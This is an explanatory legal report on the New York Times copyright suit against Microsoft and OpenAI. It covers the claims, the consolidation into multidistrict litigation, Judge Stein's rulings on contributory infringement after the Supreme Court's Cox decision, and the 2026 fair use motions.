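# Court rulings and discovery disputes in New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI

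## What is the case about, and how did it join a dozen others before one judge?

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is a copyright lawsuit in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. The Times filed it on 27 December 2023 against Microsoft and several related companies that make up OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It alleges that the defendants copied millions of its articles to build large language models (programs that generate text by predicting likely next words), and that these products' answers to users include copies and close paraphrases of its journalism. Since April 2025, the suit has been grouped with similar cases by authors and publishers before District Judge Sidney Stein. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was lawful. He had not ruled by mid-November, when *Friends of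 the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reviewed the litigation.

### What the Times alleges

The Times spent months negotiating with both companies over payment before it sued. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) has seven counts. Two of them concern contributory infringement, so they come to six kinds of claim:

- **Direct copyright infringement.** Microsoft and OpenAI themselves copied and distributed Times articles without permission.
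- **Vicarious copyright infringement.** Microsoft and some of the OpenAI companies controlled, and profited from, infringement by the others.
- **Contributory copyright infringement.** Microsoft helped OpenAI to infringe by supplying the computers. Alternatively, if the law treats ChatGPT's users as the infringers, both companies helped the users.
- **Removal of copyright management information (CMI).** The defendants stripped titles, copyright notices and similar data from the articles, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts.
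- **Unfair competition by misappropriation.** The defendants took a free ride on time-sensitive news and product recommendations that the Times had paid to gather.
- **Trademark dilution.** The defendants harmed the Times's famous marks, among other things because their models attribute false statements to the paper.

The Times asked for an injunction and put the damages in the billions of dollars. Microsoft is a defendant because it worked closely with OpenAI. According to the Times, Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI. In return, it would receive 75% of one OpenAI company's profits until it recovered its money, and a 49% stake after that. Microsoft also built and ran the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. In August 2024 the Times amended its complaint to add more articles but no new legal theories.

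In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* of April 2025, Stein drew on the complaints to describe the alleged copying, which happens at two stages. At the training stage, the companies scrape text from the web and store it in datasets. They then hold copies of the articles in computer memory, encode the text as numbers, show the model part of an article, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) so that it predicts the next word accurately.

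For this part of its case, the Times relied heavily on what OpenAI had published about its older models. In OpenAI's list of the domains in WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2, nytimes.com ranks fifth, with 333,160 entries. A successor dataset, WebText2, got 22% of the weight in GPT-3's training although it held under 4% of the text. OpenAI explained that it samples more often from datasets it considers better. Common Crawl, a third party's copy of much of the web, contains at least 16 million separate records of Times content. OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4, so the Times had to infer from these datasets that the defendants "likely" used millions of its works in full.

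Times text can appear in a model's answer to a user's prompt in two ways. The model may have memorised an article during training, or the product may fetch the article through Microsoft's Bing search engine and quote or paraphrase it at length. As an example of the first, The New York Times printed an exchange in which a user complained to ChatGPT of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", the paper's Pulitzer-winning 2012 article about an avalanche. ChatGPT responded with the article's opening, much of it word for word. Regurgitation is the term for output of long passages that match, or nearly match, text the model trained on.

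Examples like that one prove that ChatGPT could reproduce an article for a user who went looking for it, but they don't show how often it did so in ordinary use. OpenAI has since contested the case on that question. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats.

### The legal terms and the two judges

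Direct infringement means copying or distributing a protected work oneself without permission or a legal excuse. If any copying occurred during training, the companies did it themselves. But a user typed the prompt that produced the output, so the companies can argue that the user made that copy. Contributory infringement covers that possibility, since it means liability for helping or causing someone else to infringe. Microsoft attacked this claim early on by comparing its technology to the video recorder.

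The main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of protected works. Courts weigh four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. OpenAI and Microsoft argue, in Hendrix's summary, that their models "learn" from the works rather than reproducing them. The publishers reply that this is unlicensed copying and the resulting products compete with their work.

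Courts rarely reach such a defence at the start. A defendant can first file a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out a claim because the facts alleged in the complaint, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may grant when no material fact is in real dispute.

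Stein decides the motions that can end a claim, including motions to dismiss and for summary judgment. His *Order Referring Cases to a Magistrate Judge* (Stein, 2025) assigned scheduling, discovery, lesser pretrial motions and settlement to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the same court, who had already been handling discovery in the New York cases. A party can object to Wang's orders under Rule 72(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, but Stein overturns them only if he finds them clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

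OpenAI has repeatedly asked Stein to overrule Wang's orders in the disputes over evidence. In an *Order* of 20 June, Stein (2025) agreed to hear argument on OpenAI's objection to an order about preserving data. In December OpenAI (2025) asked him to overrule three more, which compelled it to hand over ChatGPT conversation logs.

### The suits that came before the transfer

Book authors sued before the newspapers did. The first suit against OpenAI in this group, *Tremblay*, began in June 2023 in the Northern District of California, the federal court for San Francisco. In September 2023 the Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, brought a class action in New York (23-cv-08292), a suit in which a few named plaintiffs seek to represent everyone in the same position. According to the Authors Guild's *New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement*, the Times's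 case was the third of its kind in that court, after the Guild's own and one by nonfiction authors.

Two more news suits followed in 2024. On 30 April the publishers of eight newspapers, among them the New York *Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post*, sued Microsoft and OpenAI (24-cv-3285). They made the same six kinds of claim as the Times, plus trademark dilution under New York State law. In June the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), the nonprofit behind *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, brought a narrower suit (24-cv-4872) for direct infringement, contributory infringement and removal of CMI. The Times, the Daily News group and CIR are the "news plaintiffs".

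The Times, Daily News and CIR cases were handled together well before any national grouping existed. In the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025), Davida Brook, Justin Nelson, Rachel Geman and other lawyers for both sides recount that Wang formally consolidated the three cases for discovery at the request of the defendants, who had told her that the cases "bring the same claims, against the same defendants, accusing the same products". In an *Order* of 31 October, Wang (2024) already listed the Daily News and CIR suits as consolidated with the Times's and dealt with the authors' cases under a separate heading. By May 2025 the news plaintiffs had pursued discovery jointly, from requests for search terms to the questioning of witnesses.

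### The transfer order of April 2025

Multidistrict litigation (MDL) groups related federal lawsuits before one judge for pretrial proceedings. A panel of seven federal judges decides when to create one. In December 2024, a lawyer for OpenAI notified the judge in California that the company would ask for an MDL covering what were then eight suits, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *OpenAI to seek transfer of AI copyright cases to multidistrict litigation (MDL)* (2024).

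The U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation ruled on 3 April 2025. According to its *Transfer Order* (2025), OpenAI wanted the cases in the Northern District of California, while Microsoft supported grouping them in either district. Of the plaintiffs who responded, only those in *Millette*, a suit over YouTube videos, backed OpenAI. The rest opposed any transfer, and each group named its own court as its second choice. The news plaintiffs proposed grouping only the New York news and DMCA cases. The Panel rejected this because those cases were already in a single district and an MDL needs more than one.

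Twelve cases went into the group, the Times's among them. Four came from California and eight were already in New York.

| Cases | Original court | Material at issue |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay*, *Silverman*, *Chabon* | Northern District of California | Books |
| *Millette* | Northern District of California | Transcripts of YouTube videos |
| *Authors Guild*, *Alter*, *Basbanes* | Southern District of New York | Books |
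| *New York Times*, *Daily News*, *CIR* | Southern District of New York | News articles |
| *Raw Story*, *The Intercept* | Southern District of New York | News articles (DMCA claims only) |

The Panel centralized the cases mainly because they would all need the same large and technical body of evidence about how the defendants designed and trained their models. One judge could prevent duplicate discovery and conflicting rulings, and save everyone's resources. The plaintiffs who opposed this argued that their claims were too different. The Panel accepted the differences but found that the overlap on training outweighed them, and noted that a judge can run separate tracks within an MDL.

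The judges in the two states were already coordinating discovery informally, but that didn't help the plaintiffs either. The Panel called the coordination "commendable", yet two sets of judges would still have had to resolve the same disputes. The plaintiffs also argued that the cases were too far along, but the lawyers had taken only four depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses), and the class actions alone needed at least forty more. The two sides had failed to agree on how to share those witnesses and spent much of the hearing blaming each other for that.

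A last objection was that OpenAI, in a January 2024 agreement with the New York authors, had waived its right to ask for an MDL. The Panel did not decide what the agreement meant, because it can group cases on its own initiative.

OpenAI got the cases grouped, but not in the court it had asked for. The Panel chose New York because eight of the twelve cases were there and Stein already had six of them. By then, judges in that courthouse had issued conflicting rulings. Judge Jed Rakoff had let *The Intercept*'s CMI claim go ahead, while another judge had dismissed a similar claim by Raw Story. The transfer did not resolve the conflict. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re* (2025) recounts that the court refused to revive Raw Story's claim, holding that inconsistency with another case in the group was not an "extraordinary circumstance".

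### What the grouping changed

An MDL joins cases for pretrial work only. Each case keeps its own number and parties, and any case not resolved before trial returns to the court it came from. This matters little for the Times, since its case began in New York, but the California authors expressly reserved their right to return. Pretrial work includes summary judgment, so Stein can rule on fair use for every case in the group, and any case he ends that way will not go back for trial.

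Judge Stein's *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025) opened a common docket (25-md-3143), paused all deadlines and kept earlier orders in force. At the first conference, on 22 May, he appointed lead lawyers for the news cases. He told the author plaintiffs to choose a single interim counsel instead of the committee they had proposed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues case management order for MDL suits v. OpenAI* (2025). The author plaintiffs later merged their claims into one class complaint, described by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, while the news plaintiffs kept their separate complaints.

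Both sides wanted one schedule, with a common date for motions such as summary judgment. The plaintiffs proposed March 2026 for those motions, but they came about six months later. Discovery disputes now cover the whole group of cases, so OpenAI filed its December 2025 objections about chat logs in all of them.

The group has kept growing. Ziff Davis, the publisher of IGN and Everyday Health, sued OpenAI in Delaware in April 2025. Its case joined in time for the May conference, bringing the number of cases alongside the Times's to a dozen. OpenAI had alerted the Panel to that suit, then suggested that Stein pause it or limit its claims. By December 2025 there were 16 cases, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *List of OpenAI's losses in discovery grows long* (2025) argued that the request for an MDL had backfired, since OpenAI had lost nearly every major dispute before Wang and Stein. That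 may be right, but nobody can know how a California judge would have ruled. A suit by the journalist John Carreyrou and others joined in May 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *John Carreyrou's copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases* (2026).

Within the MDL, the book and news cases remain on separate tracks. The authors mainly object to the use of their books for training. The news plaintiffs also object to the outputs, so their discovery extends to Bing's search index, Copilot (Microsoft's chatbot) and how the defendants got past paywalls. In May 2025, only the news cases included DMCA claims or contributory claims based on infringement by users, according to the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement*. The authors also need Stein to certify a class before they can represent anyone but themselves. The Times is suing only for itself, over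 more than 10 million registered works.

The split also affects fair use. The fourth factor is harm to the market for the original work, and the news plaintiffs planned to present evidence about the market for news, not books. Stein could find harm in one market but not the other, and so reach different conclusions for the two groups.

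## Did Microsoft's comparison with the video recorder succeed?

Judge Stein rejected the comparison in April 2025. But less than a year later, the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory infringement in a music piracy case, and as a result the Times dropped the claim that Microsoft had used the comparison to contest.

### The Betamax rule

In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios argued that Sony contributed to copyright infringement by selling the Betamax video recorder, which viewers used to tape television programmes at home. A closely divided Supreme Court disagreed. It held that taping a programme to watch it later, known as "time-shifting", was fair use, so the recorder had a substantial lawful purpose. Under the resulting rule, a company does not commit contributory infringement merely by selling a product capable of "substantial noninfringing uses",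 even if some buyers will use it to infringe.

The Court limited this rule in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. It held that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses.

### Microsoft's motion and the Times's reply

On 4 March 2024 Microsoft asked the court to dismiss part of the Times's complaint. Its brief opened with Jack Valenti, the head of the Motion Picture Association of America, who told Congress in 1982 that the video recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". Hollywood prospered anyway, and Microsoft argued that the Times was likewise panicking over a new technology. Microsoft called copyright law "no more an obstacle to the LLM than it was to the VCR", a line that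 the patent lawyers Rich and Borella highlighted.

Microsoft's *Memorandum in Support of Partial Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2024) attacked only three claims: removal of copyright management information (CMI), misappropriation, and contributory infringement "based on user outputs". Microsoft did not seek to dismiss the claim over training itself, and said it would defend the training as fair use at summary judgment. Nor did it challenge the Times's other contributory claim, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe by supplying the computers. The comparison with the video recorder therefore mattered legally to only one claim, the Times's fallback that both companies had helped ChatGPT's users infringe.

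Microsoft answered that the Times had named no real user who infringed and had not shown that Microsoft knew of one. In a passage that the copyright news site TorrentFreak reproduced, Microsoft said the Times had shown at most that the company was aware "that someone could use a GPT-based product to infringe". Microsoft said people could also use the VCR, word processors and hard drives to infringe.

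Two weeks later the Times replied that "Sony didn't copy movies and television shows to build VCRs", whereas the defendants had copied millions of articles to build their models. As Rich recounts, the Times added that a recorder does not come preloaded with millions of programmes, ready to play when someone supplies the opening scene. The Times argued that Sony would have lost if it had built its recorders out of films to make rival films.

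This reply mixes up two kinds of copying. The Betamax rule concerns copies that customers make, but the companies themselves copied articles to build the models, and the Times was already suing them directly for that. The Times still needed a reason why the way a product is made should affect liability for what customers do with it, and Stein later supplied one.

The Times also made a simpler argument about timing. MLex's *New York Times says Microsoft’s motion to dismiss in US copyright case* (2024) quotes the newspaper's point that *Sony* was decided "after a five-week trial", while the Times had not yet taken any discovery.

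### Why Stein let the claim go ahead

In his opinion for the Southern District of New York, dated 4 April 2025, Stein started from *Gershwin Publishing Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. Under *Gershwin*, a person who knows of someone else's infringement is liable for contributory infringement if he "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. The plaintiffs relied on material contribution, which means substantially helping the infringement. They had to allege plausibly that users infringed, that the defendants knew, and that the defendants materially contributed. OpenAI and Microsoft disputed only the first two.

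As evidence of infringement by users, the Times had attached more than 100 pages of sample outputs and pointed to "widely publicized" instances of people extracting copyrighted text. The defendants relied on *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998). In that case West, a legal publisher, alleged that a CD-ROM maker was liable for infringement by its users, who could in theory have used the discs to reconstruct West's arrangement of court opinions. West lost because it could not show that anyone except its own lawyer had done this.

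This parallel has some merit, since OpenAI had accused the Times of "hacking" ChatGPT to get its samples. Stein distinguished West's case partly by the number of examples and the publicity. He also relied on the stage of the lawsuit, because the court had ruled against West at summary judgment, while the Times only had to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery would turn up more examples. Discovery later turned up very few, by the count of OpenAI's expert.

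The two sides also disagreed about what counts as knowledge. The defendants wanted the standard of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, where OpenAI had hoped to send the cases. That standard requires actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement, or wilful blindness to them. Stein applied New York's standard, which requires only that defendants "know or have reason to know" of the infringement. A general sense that someone might infringe is not enough, but a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew of any particular infringement.

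The allegations easily met that standard. The Times had told the companies that their tools infringed its work, and people at OpenAI had talked about internal disagreements over copyright. According to the plaintiffs, the companies also knew that a model trained on the plaintiffs' articles would "inevitably" display some of them.

That left the video recorder. Stein gave three reasons why *Sony* did not end the claim:

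1. **The stage of the case.** The courts had decided *Sony* and *Grokster* on evidence, at summary judgment or after trial. Stein had only the complaints, and only had to ask whether they were plausible.
2. **The legal theory.** As Stein read them, *Sony* and *Grokster* stop a court from inferring that a seller intends infringement just because its product can be used for it. Neither decision discussed material contribution, which depends on knowledge and help, so a product's lawful uses were no answer to it.
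3. **The facts.** Sony's contact with a customer ended at the sale, whereas the defendants' models answer each prompt, which gives the companies an "ongoing relationship" with users at the moment of infringement. And Sony had not built its recorder from other people's works.

Stein used *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911) to explain why that last fact matters. Kalem had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to middlemen, who arranged for its exhibition. The Supreme Court held Kalem liable. The *Sony* court later explained that Kalem had supplied the work itself in a new medium, and not only the means of infringing. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI and Microsoft did the same by giving users both a tool and the articles to copy with it. The Times's reply had not explained that how a company makes its product can determine whether it supplies a machine or the work.

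The reason about legal theory was the most important of the three, because it would have let the claim survive even after trial. It was also the most vulnerable to challenge. Stein supported it by quoting a 2018 appeals court ruling against Cox Communications, an internet provider, and by 2026 Cox had taken another case to the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court changes the test

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Sony was on the side of the copyright owners. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 apparent infringements by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The music companies won a billion-dollar verdict on the theory that Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

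On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service is "not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses".

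Knowledge of infringement alone is not enough for contributory liability. Cox met neither test, as Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* explains. Cox had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and cut off some subscribers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept material contribution as a basis for liability.

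The Times could no longer rely on the theory under which Stein had let its claim proceed. On 11 June OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' formal statements of claim and defence. Two weeks later, in *The Times’s Response to OpenAI’s Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the newspaper offered to drop its claim about users against both companies.

To save the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to infringe, the Times wanted to rewrite it to fit *Cox*. The new version would allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and had given OpenAI tools tailored to infringing. The Times wrote that the "principal object" of the services in question was "to download copyrighted works". It also argued that the change in the law was a good reason to amend, and that no more discovery was needed because the evidence was already in hand. The Daily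 News (2026) plaintiffs made a parallel request, and OpenAI consented on condition that they drop with prejudice the claim about users, meaning that they could not bring it again.

### The order of August 2026

On 6 August, Stein dismissed with prejudice the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft that were based on infringement by users. He denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the plaintiffs had "agreed to exactly what OpenAI sought". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces the operative part of his order.

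He refused to let the Times and the Daily News group bring the new theories against Microsoft. In reasoning quoted in a later Microsoft brief (2026), he wrote that *Cox* had not created the inducement and tailoring theories. Both were available before, and the newspapers had chosen a different one. Switching now, he reasoned, would mean "reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent" and into whether its services to OpenAI were tailored to infringement.

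This is procedurally sound but hard on the Times. Until March 2026 it had little reason to try to prove intent, because Stein had accepted the easier theory. He held that the new allegations came too late, not that they were wrong, so nobody has tested the newspapers' evidence about Microsoft against *Cox*.

The order dismissed claims "premised on alleged direct infringement by end users", but not the original claim that Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's own infringement. Stein only refused to allow the proposed rewrite of that claim. It survived for only a few weeks. Microsoft asked the plaintiffs to withdraw it on 11 August, and the Times and the Daily News group did so in their next amended complaints. CIR had already dropped its contributory claim, so none of the three news cases now contains one.

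Stein treated Ziff Davis, the online publisher that joined the group later, slightly differently. He dismissed its active contributory claim with prejudice, but dismissed without prejudice its claims about newer models, including o1 and GPT-5, which had been on hold. Ziff Davis may therefore bring those claims again, although it would have to satisfy *Cox*.

### One article under three tests

Suppose a reader without a subscription gets ChatGPT to reproduce a paywalled Times article, and a court finds that the reader infringed copyright. Is OpenAI liable for helping?

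Under *Sony*, OpenAI is not liable just for offering ChatGPT, because people also use it to draft letters and write code. The Times would have to argue, as Stein did, that *Sony* doesn't apply to a company that produces the copy on request from text it collected itself.

The *Gershwin* test is much easier for the Times to meet. The newspaper had warned OpenAI about such copying, which gave the company reason to know of it, and OpenAI's model supplied the words. That is enough for material contribution, and the letters and code are irrelevant.

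Under *Cox* the Times has to prove intent. In 2024 it cited a press report that ChatGPT's "Browse with Bing" feature went offline after people used it to get around paywalls. This helped the Times under *Gershwin* because it suggested that the companies knew about the infringement, but under *Cox* it helps OpenAI, since a company that switches off a feature to stop infringement is not encouraging it. ChatGPT also has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. The Times would lose unless it found evidence that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a way past paywalls.

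Microsoft's position would be even stronger if it had only supplied the computers. But *Cox* protects a company only from liability for what someone else does. If a court decides that OpenAI made the copy when its system generated the answer, the Times can still sue OpenAI for direct infringement.

### How far Microsoft was right

Microsoft was largely right on the law. It argued in 2024 that a company is not liable merely because it knows people could infringe with its general-purpose product, and that is now the Supreme Court's rule. The test for whether a service is tailored to infringement is close to the reverse of the Betamax rule. Microsoft also got more than it asked for, since its motion never challenged the claim about helping OpenAI.

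Stein rejected the comparison itself, and the Times dropped the claim before he had to reconsider. He has acknowledged that material contribution is no longer a valid theory, but he has not applied the two *Cox* tests to a chatbot. One of his two factual distinctions, the defendants' ongoing relationship with users, looks weak now, because Cox, an internet provider, also had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and still won. The other, that the defendants built their product from the plaintiffs' works, has no counterpart in *Cox*. It probably belongs in the dispute over direct infringement and fair use, which the 2024 motion left for later.

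Stein may still have to apply the new tests, because the book authors refused to withdraw their own contributory claim against Microsoft. They argue that Microsoft built OpenAI a "bespoke" and "tailored" supercomputer. In its motion of 4 September 2026, Microsoft replied that it had tailored the machine for training, not for infringement. The authors themselves say that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or public-domain works, and Microsoft points out that OpenAI could have done so on the same computer. No ruling has been reported yet.

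## What else did the 2025 ruling decide, and which claims remain?

Stein dismissed several of the newspapers' smaller claims in 2025. Their main claim is that OpenAI and Microsoft directly infringed copyright by copying articles for training. Neither company asked Stein to dismiss that claim for recent copying, so that part remained. The companies' defence is fair use, which he did not decide.

On 26 March 2025 he issued a short order with the results and promised to give his reasons "expeditiously". He gave them in a Southern District of New York opinion on 4 April. Nobody had asked him to dismiss the whole case, although TheWrap's *New York Times' OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit to Move Forward, Federal Judge Rules* reported that he had refused to dismiss it.

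In the table, "both" means OpenAI and Microsoft, and "may refile" means that Stein dismissed a claim without prejudice.

| Claim | The Times | Daily News group | CIR | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement, last three years before suit | Not challenged | Not challenged | Not challenged | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Direct infringement, older copying | Kept against OpenAI | Kept against OpenAI | Not challenged | Awaiting summary judgment |
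| Direct infringement by summaries ("abridgments") | Not at issue | Not at issue | Dismissed with prejudice on OpenAI's motion | Over |
| Vicarious infringement | Not challenged | Not challenged | Not claimed | No dismissal reported |
| Contributory infringement | Kept against both | Kept against both | Kept against both | Claims based on users' infringement dismissed August 2026; plaintiffs withdrew the rest |
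| Removing CMI | Dismissed against both, may refile | Kept against OpenAI; dismissed against Microsoft, may refile | Kept against OpenAI; dismissed against Microsoft, may refile | Live against OpenAI in all three cases |
| Distributing copies without CMI | Dismissed against both, may refile | Dismissed against both, may refile | Dismissed against both, may refile | Absent from OpenAI's 2026 motion |
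| Unfair competition by misappropriation | Dismissed with prejudice | Dismissed with prejudice | Not claimed | Over |
| Trademark dilution | Not challenged | Kept (federal and New York claims) | Not claimed | Dismissed August 2026 |

### The time limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue once a claim "accrues". OpenAI argued that the Times and the Daily News group were too late to sue over the datasets it had built for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020. This argument was a serious threat to the Times, whose most detailed evidence concerns those datasets.

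Courts in New York apply the discovery rule, under which the three years start only when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. OpenAI therefore had to show that the Times should have known by 27 December 2020, three years before it sued. It pointed to a November 2020 Times article in which the reporter Cade Metz wrote that GPT-3 learned from "nearly a trillion words" on blogs, social media and the rest of the internet.

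Stein held that the article did not put the paper on notice. Metz had described training on the internet in general, while the lawsuit concerns the copying of particular Times articles. Copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and the federal appeals court for New York had recently refused to hold "sophisticated" owners to a stricter standard. Stein added that discovery might still show the newspapers knew earlier. OpenAI did not raise the argument again when it asked for summary judgment in the news cases.

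### Removing copyright notices

The DMCA prohibits intentionally removing CMI while knowing, or having reason to know, that this will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. OpenAI and Microsoft first argued that the newspapers had suffered no real harm, because the stripped text sat in private training datasets. Raw Story had lost on that argument, but Stein followed Rakoff's ruling for *The Intercept*. He found the injury close enough to the harm from ordinary copyright infringement, and accepted that hiding the source of copied text could cost a newspaper subscriptions and licence fees.

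The Times still lost because it had not explained how the removal happened. It inferred from the lack of CMI in ChatGPT's answers that OpenAI must have stripped it out before training. Stein pointed out that the answers were only excerpts, so the titles and notices could have stayed in the training data without appearing in the output. The Times also alleged that the training process removes CMI "by design", but gave no details.

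The Daily News group and CIR alleged that OpenAI built WebText with Dragnet and Newspaper, two programs that extract the text of an article from a web page. Dragnet keeps the main article and discards the rest, including footers and copyright notices. Newspaper cannot extract those notices either. According to CIR, OpenAI also chose not to collect authors and titles with Newspaper, because it wanted the results to match Dragnet's. The programs' behaviour was public knowledge and OpenAI employs skilled data scientists, so Stein found it plausible that OpenAI removed the CMI on purpose. No plaintiff had alleged any facts about Microsoft removing CMI.

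WebText also contained Times articles, so the Times lost because of how it drafted its complaint, and it has since revived the claim. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contests a CMI claim by all the news plaintiffs and cites the Times's third amended complaint. OpenAI argues that it did not remove CMI intentionally, because it wanted usable prose and lost the CMI as a side effect. It also argues that removing CMI for a fair use cannot conceal an infringement, because fair use is not infringement. If Stein agrees with this second argument, the CMI claim over training will largely depend on his fair use ruling.

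A second DMCA claim concerned distributing copies of works with the CMI removed. The Times and the Daily News group relied on text that ChatGPT had regurgitated, but Stein held that excerpts are not "copies" of a work under this provision. Other courts had required a defendant to reproduce all or nearly all of a work. The Times's examples covered small parts of articles, often came from several prompts, and sometimes gave passages out of order. Nearly all the examples in its main exhibit stopped mid-sentence. Stein reasoned that a looser reading could make anyone who posted a few block quotes without the byline liable.

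CIR argued instead that OpenAI and Microsoft passed stripped copies to each other. Its main evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data". In context, Nadella was reassuring customers that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Stein found that the remark proved nothing about CIR's articles.

The Daily News group's *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) has a stronger example of copying than those excerpts. It alleges that an answer from Copilot contained a whole *Chicago Tribune* article, verbatim, one day after publication.

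### "Hot news"

The Times and the Daily News group also alleged unfair competition under state law. Federal copyright law displaces most state claims about copying, with a narrow exception for "hot news" that dates from a 1918 Supreme Court case between two news agencies. To use it, a publisher must show at least that its information is time-sensitive, that the defendant free-rides on the work of gathering it, and that this threatens the existence of the publisher's product. Free-riding here means selling someone else's news as one's own.

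Stein rejected the claim partly because of the newspapers' own prompts. In many, the user asked a chatbot for an article by its title, often naming the publisher. In others, the user quoted a passage and got the next one. Either way, the user already knew where the text came from, so Stein saw no plausible allegation that the companies had passed it off as their own. The newspapers also had not alleged that ChatGPT reproduced the quoted articles while they were still fresh enough to earn money as news.

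The Times made a similar claim about Wirecutter, its product-review site. At the hearing, it suggested that guides to Black Friday sales are time-sensitive. But its complaint described a catalogue built up over years, and alleged that Wirecutter lost commissions when chatbots left out its sales links. The chatbots had also credited Wirecutter by name. Stein accepted that the Times might well have suffered harm, but held that the harm was a matter for copyright law.

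Prompts that identify an article can efficiently show that a model has memorised it, but they are poor evidence that anyone was misled about the source. OpenAI now makes this argument against the CMI claim as well. Its expert examined 68 alleged regurgitations and concluded that a user would have known the source in 63 of them.

### Trademarks, summaries and two later rulings

Four of the Daily News group's papers alleged that the chatbots diluted their trademarks by attributing inaccurate writing to them. OpenAI argued that the papers were not famous enough to be protected by the federal dilution law. Stein disagreed, citing more than a century of publication, readers in all 50 states and a combined 30 Pulitzer Prizes. He also rejected Microsoft's argument that New York's dilution law unconstitutionally regulated business in other states.

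In its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times asked to drop its own trademark claims "in the interest of judicial economy", and Stein dismissed the trademark claims in August 2026. The next month, OpenAI described the news plaintiffs' remaining claims as copyright infringement and removal of CMI.

The "abridgments" in CIR's claim were ChatGPT and Copilot summaries of its articles, mostly in bullet points. Copyright protects the wording and arrangement of an article but not the facts in it. Stein found that the summaries did not infringe because they gave the facts in a different order, style and sentence structure from the articles.

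In October 2025 Stein reached the opposite result for novels. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI had compared ChatGPT's summaries of the authors' books to CIR's bullet points, but he let the authors' claim over outputs proceed. He wrote that a summary of George R.R. Martin's work could infringe by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", according to The Epoch Times' *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025). The results are consistent because a novel's plot is invented, unlike the facts in a news report. Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025) of 15 December addressed Ziff Davis's nine claims, which included two kinds the Times had not made, unjust enrichment and bypassing technical barriers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists trademark and DMCA allegations among those he dismissed.

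### The fair use motions

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked for summary judgment. The Intercept and Ziff Davis had joined the three news plaintiffs, and together the five assert rights in 10.8 million articles. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the two sides' accounts of the evidence "barely overlap". The public versions of the filings black out many traffic and revenue figures, so outsiders cannot check some of the most important evidence.

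The first fair use factor favours transformative uses, whose purpose differs from the original's. OpenAI argues that journalists write articles for people to read, whereas it used the articles to extract language patterns and facts about the world so that a model could write new text. Two federal judges in California accepted similar arguments in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though neither decision binds Stein. One judge called the use "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes".

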